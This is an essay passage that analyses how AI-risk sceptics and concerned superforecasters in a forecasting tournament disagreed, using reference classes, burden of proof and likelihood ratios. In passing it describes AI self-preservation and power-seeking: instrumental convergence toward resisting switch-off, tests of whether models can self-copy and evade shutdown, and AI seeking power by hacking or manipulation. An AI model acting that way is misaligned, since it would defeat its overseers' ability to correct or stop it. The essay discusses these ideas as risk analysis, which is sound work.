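The sceptics expected the world to change slowly. In their view, new technology takes a long time to spread, and people respond to dangers as they appear. They also thought extinction would require a long chain of events. Someone would have to build AI far more capable than people, and the AI would have to acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone. It would then have to defeat every attempt to stop it, and reach even the most remote communities.

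The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. As humans spread around the world, large mammals died out on most continents. On this view, survival is the outcome that requires a long chain of events. Researchers must learn how to give AI safe goals, and competing companies and governments must be careful enough to apply what the researchers learn. One concerned participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

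Both sides multiply probabilities along a chain, so their results depend on how many steps they list, as Hanson's did for alien visitors. The results also depend on how the steps combine. Suppose there are three independent safeguards against catastrophe, each with a 30% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough to save humanity, the probability of catastrophe is 2.7%, because all three have to fail. If humanity needs all three to work, the probability is 66%. The odds differ by a factor of 69. A sceptic and a concerned participant could therefore agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail and still disagree nearly as much as the two medians do. They would do better to discuss whether, for example, governments could still shut down an AI that had acquired dangerous goals than who bears the burden of proof.

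In the comments on a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one reader argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned side because it predicts a break with history. No technology has come close to killing everyone, the reader said, so sceptics can point to the record, while the concerned side needs a theory of why the future will be different. Another reader replied that this might explain the long theoretical arguments but did not make them any better. Such arguments about the future are usually wrong, this reader said, and one that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is probably not good enough.

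The second reader has a point, but the failure to persuade superforecasters is strong evidence against the argument only if they would probably have accepted a sound one. The study gives some reason to doubt that, because neither side put much trust in the other's judgment. Alignment researchers work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. If three of five prominent ones halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics had also failed to persuade the concerned group.

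### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters have to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, so "the record" can mean several things. Babbage's rule for exceptions to uniform experience gives a probability of 1 in m + 2 that the next case will be an exception, where m is the number of past cases without one. If humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, the rule puts the chance that the next century will be the last at about 0.03%. This is probably too low, because only a species that has survived can make the calculation.

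Species that encountered a more intelligent one had much worse prospects, but the effect varied, with large mammals doing badly and cockroaches doing well. One sceptic asked who in their right mind would try to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. Members of the concerned group answered that AI might kill people without wanting them dead, as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. Sceptics could also cite the reference class of technological scares that came to little, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

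A forecaster who is unsure which reference class is right should average over them. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that humanity's own survival record is the right guide and a 10% chance that large mammals are, and that the large-mammal comparison implies a 50% chance of extinction this century. The overall probability is then about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the large-mammal comparison, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. To get down to 0.12%, the forecaster would have to be more than 99.8% sure that this comparison is wrong. A concerned participant made the same point, saying that conflicting reference classes should "at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

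A sceptic can fairly object that 50% is too high, because AI would also have to become that much more intelligent than people in time to cause extinction by 2100. But even at 5%, the sceptic still has to be about 98% sure that the comparison is wrong.

### What the warming example shows

A prior can also come from sources other than past cases. *Extraordinary claims*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, proposes that a claim is extraordinary if it includes complicated details that nothing yet supports, or if it conflicts with deep, well-tested regularities in how the world works. Terrible consequences, an expensive remedy or someone's motive to lie do not by themselves make a claim extraordinary. A stranger offering to rent you a flat in New York may be a swindler, which makes his word weaker evidence, but owning a flat in New York is not extraordinary.

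The article's main example is the claim that adding a lot of carbon dioxide to the air will warm the Earth, as someone might have judged it before seeing temperature records. A critic might object that the average summer temperature in his country has never exceeded 30°C. But scientists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light far more precisely than they can predict summer temperatures, and the gas affects those temperatures, not the other way round. If the planet then failed to warm, people would look for something they had missed, such as plants absorbing the extra gas, rather than conclude that infrared light had changed its behaviour. Predicting no warming therefore requires an extra, unsupported assumption, which makes it the more extraordinary claim, even though every summer on record seems to favour it.

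Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled (RealClimate, 2017). The modern figure is about 3°C, give or take a degree. *My footnote about global warming* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, includes the argument that basic physics and chemistry virtually require such an effect, so anyone who disbelieves in it needs a powerful argument.

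Econlib quotes a sceptic about man-made warming who wanted results that are "extremely unlikely to occur unless X is true", and calls this standard strangely strict. If physics alone puts the odds of man-made warming at 9 to 1 in favour, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough to be 95% sure. The sceptic's standard would make sense for someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 and so needed a ratio of 1,900 to be equally sure. But that person would first have to explain what was wrong with the physics.

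These tests do not clearly favour either side of the debate about AI. Extinction is not improbable just because it is horrifying, and humanity's long survival is a surface pattern, like the summers, that a new cause could end. But the fate of large mammals is also a surface pattern, and the concerned group has no mechanism as well established as the physics of carbon dioxide. The mechanism it cites most is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but said nobody had shown it was likely.

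Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought powerful AI was likely, a prediction most people in 2023 would have found extraordinary. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

### "There is no proof"

People who reject a claim because "there is no proof" often started with a low prior. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance and then hears a weak argument for it will still give it about 1%, so the disbelief comes from the prior, not from the weak argument. It is more informative to say that the claim seemed very unlikely to begin with and nothing has changed that, because the other person can then ask why it seemed so unlikely.

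A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence should have turned up if the claim were true. A theory that today's chatbots will be openly hostile loses most of its credibility if they are helpful, but a theory that AI becomes dangerous only once it can outwit its makers predicts little that is observable before then. Its supporters should still say what they expect to see, or their theory will be as hard to refute as the existence of Kipping and Wright's hiding aliens.

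How hard people have looked for good arguments also matters. A sceptic who spends 80 hours on the best available arguments and finds them weaker than expected has a reason to lower their estimate of the risk, since true claims tend to have better arguments than false ones. Four of the sceptics in the study lowered their estimates, while five raised them.

### The same answer, different likelihood ratios

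The participants also forecast dozens of events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimate of the risk. The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down.

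The table shows the answers of two participants, whom the researchers call Flint and Riley, and the median for each group. Flint and Riley each found the question about as informative as their group typically did. The last column gives the odds of catastrophe after a yes divided by the odds after a no.

| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
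| Flint, sceptic | 1% | 1.30% | 1.10% | 1.2 |
| Riley, concerned | 55% | 35% | 23.89% | 1.7 |
| Median sceptic | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 10 |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 25% | 22.78% | 1.1 |

The concerned side would respond more to the answer if we judge by Flint and Riley, but the sceptics would respond far more if we judge by the medians. Both comparisons are correct. But with only 11 people in each group and such varied opinions, the medians in different columns can come from different people, so we shouldn't conclude that either side is more open to evidence.

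Flint's answers are the most puzzling. If a person gives a result a chance p, that result can raise their probability for a claim by at most a factor of 1/p. Riley thought a yes more likely than not, so it could never have raised Riley's 30% above about 55%. Flint gave a yes a 1% chance, so it could have changed Flint's opinion completely, yet Flint's answers implied that it would hardly change it at all. Flint evidently saw little connection between these abilities and extinction. Another sceptic explained that the abilities might be barely present, that an AI with them need not harm anyone, and that people would respond by improving their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants said that a yes would reassure them, because it would show that the tests had caught the danger in time.

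Agreeing about the evidence would not have brought the two sides together quickly either. If both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, the odds remain 208 times apart. The probabilities converge only when the evidence is overwhelming: with a shared ratio of 10,000, the median sceptic would reach 92% and the median concerned participant 99.96%. Weak evidence therefore always counts under linear updating, but it may not settle an argument.

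The stated ratios were not very stable. One question described a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% figure was lower than their estimate for the case in which the incidents never happened.

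### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This record gives little reason to trust one group over the other, but both now have reason to expect faster progress than they did in 2022.

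The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

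*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that two researchers known for expecting human-level AI soon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Updating on mixed evidence should produce reversals like these, although they can also look like indecision.

Misbehaviour by AI is harder to weigh than progress. One of the 2023 questions asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it had sought power, for example by hacking, manipulating people or taking over computers. If this happened, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, compared with 0.12% if it did not. The median concerned participant would put it at 30%, compared with 18%. The odds would differ by factors of only 1.7 and 2. A model that breaks the rules in a test should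 usually count for less, since AI that people will eventually learn to control might do that too. Several such reports about closely related models are not independent evidence, just as the witnesses to a miracle may share a source.

In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension is evidence for the concerned side's view that AI is becoming dangerous, but also for the sceptics' view that society will react before a catastrophe.

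In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow, with AI only a capable assistant, and 10% if it was rapid, with AI matching the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Specialists in the 2022 tournament had given a similar catastrophe a 12% probability, but they were different people, so the lower figures do not show that anyone became less worried.

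Most forecasters do not consider smaller disasters extraordinary. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

### How far should a sceptic have moved?

Under a sliding bar set at a 95% standard of proof, a sceptic who ended the 2023 study at the median of 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16,000 to accept that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. No evidence since then comes close, so the verdict should be the same in December 2026 as it was in May 2023.

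A person who updates linearly has to estimate the ratio. There are at least three rough ways to do this. The first uses what the sceptics said would change their forecasts. If AI became good enough at forecasting, their median would be 0.20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the sceptics' odds would be about 1.2 times as high as if it did not. Treating both as having happened gives about 0.24%, twice the 2023 figure.

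The second way uses the sceptics' timetable. They were far more worried about later centuries than about this one. For a wider group of disasters, including the loss of half the population, their median probabilities were 7.6% by 2100 and a further 12% by 2200. If all the risk they expected by 2200 came by 2100 instead, the probability for this century would be about 20%, which roughly triples the odds.

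The third way uses the experts' estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, which differ by a factor of 5.4 in odds. That factor is an upper limit, because a sceptic in 2023 must already have given rapid progress some chance.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Sceptic's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None since 2023 | 1 | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' own stated updates | 2 | 0.24% |
| Dangers arrive a century early | 3 | 0.36% |
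| Certainty that progress is rapid | at most 5.4 | at most 0.65% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 10 | 1.2% |
| Enough to match the concerned median | 208 | 20% |
| Enough for a 95% standard of proof | 16,000 | 95% |

The first three estimates should not be multiplied, because all of them mainly reflect faster progress. They suggest the sceptic should have moved from about 1 in 830 to somewhere between 1 in 400 and 1 in 150. On a logarithmic scale, that is between an eighth and a third of the way to the concerned group's median. A sceptic who still says exactly 0.12% has ignored some evidence, unless something reassuring has offset it, but moving to 20% would require evidence beyond the table.

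Reversing the burden of proof would not affect this sceptic, who is more than 99% sure that humanity will avoid such a catastrophe and so could meet a 95% standard of proof. It would matter a great deal to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, because they cannot meet that standard for claiming either that it will happen or that it won't.

Neither the burden of proof nor Bayesian updating is enough to decide how to respond to a 0.5% risk, because the decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Several sceptics thought even their own low estimates were alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.
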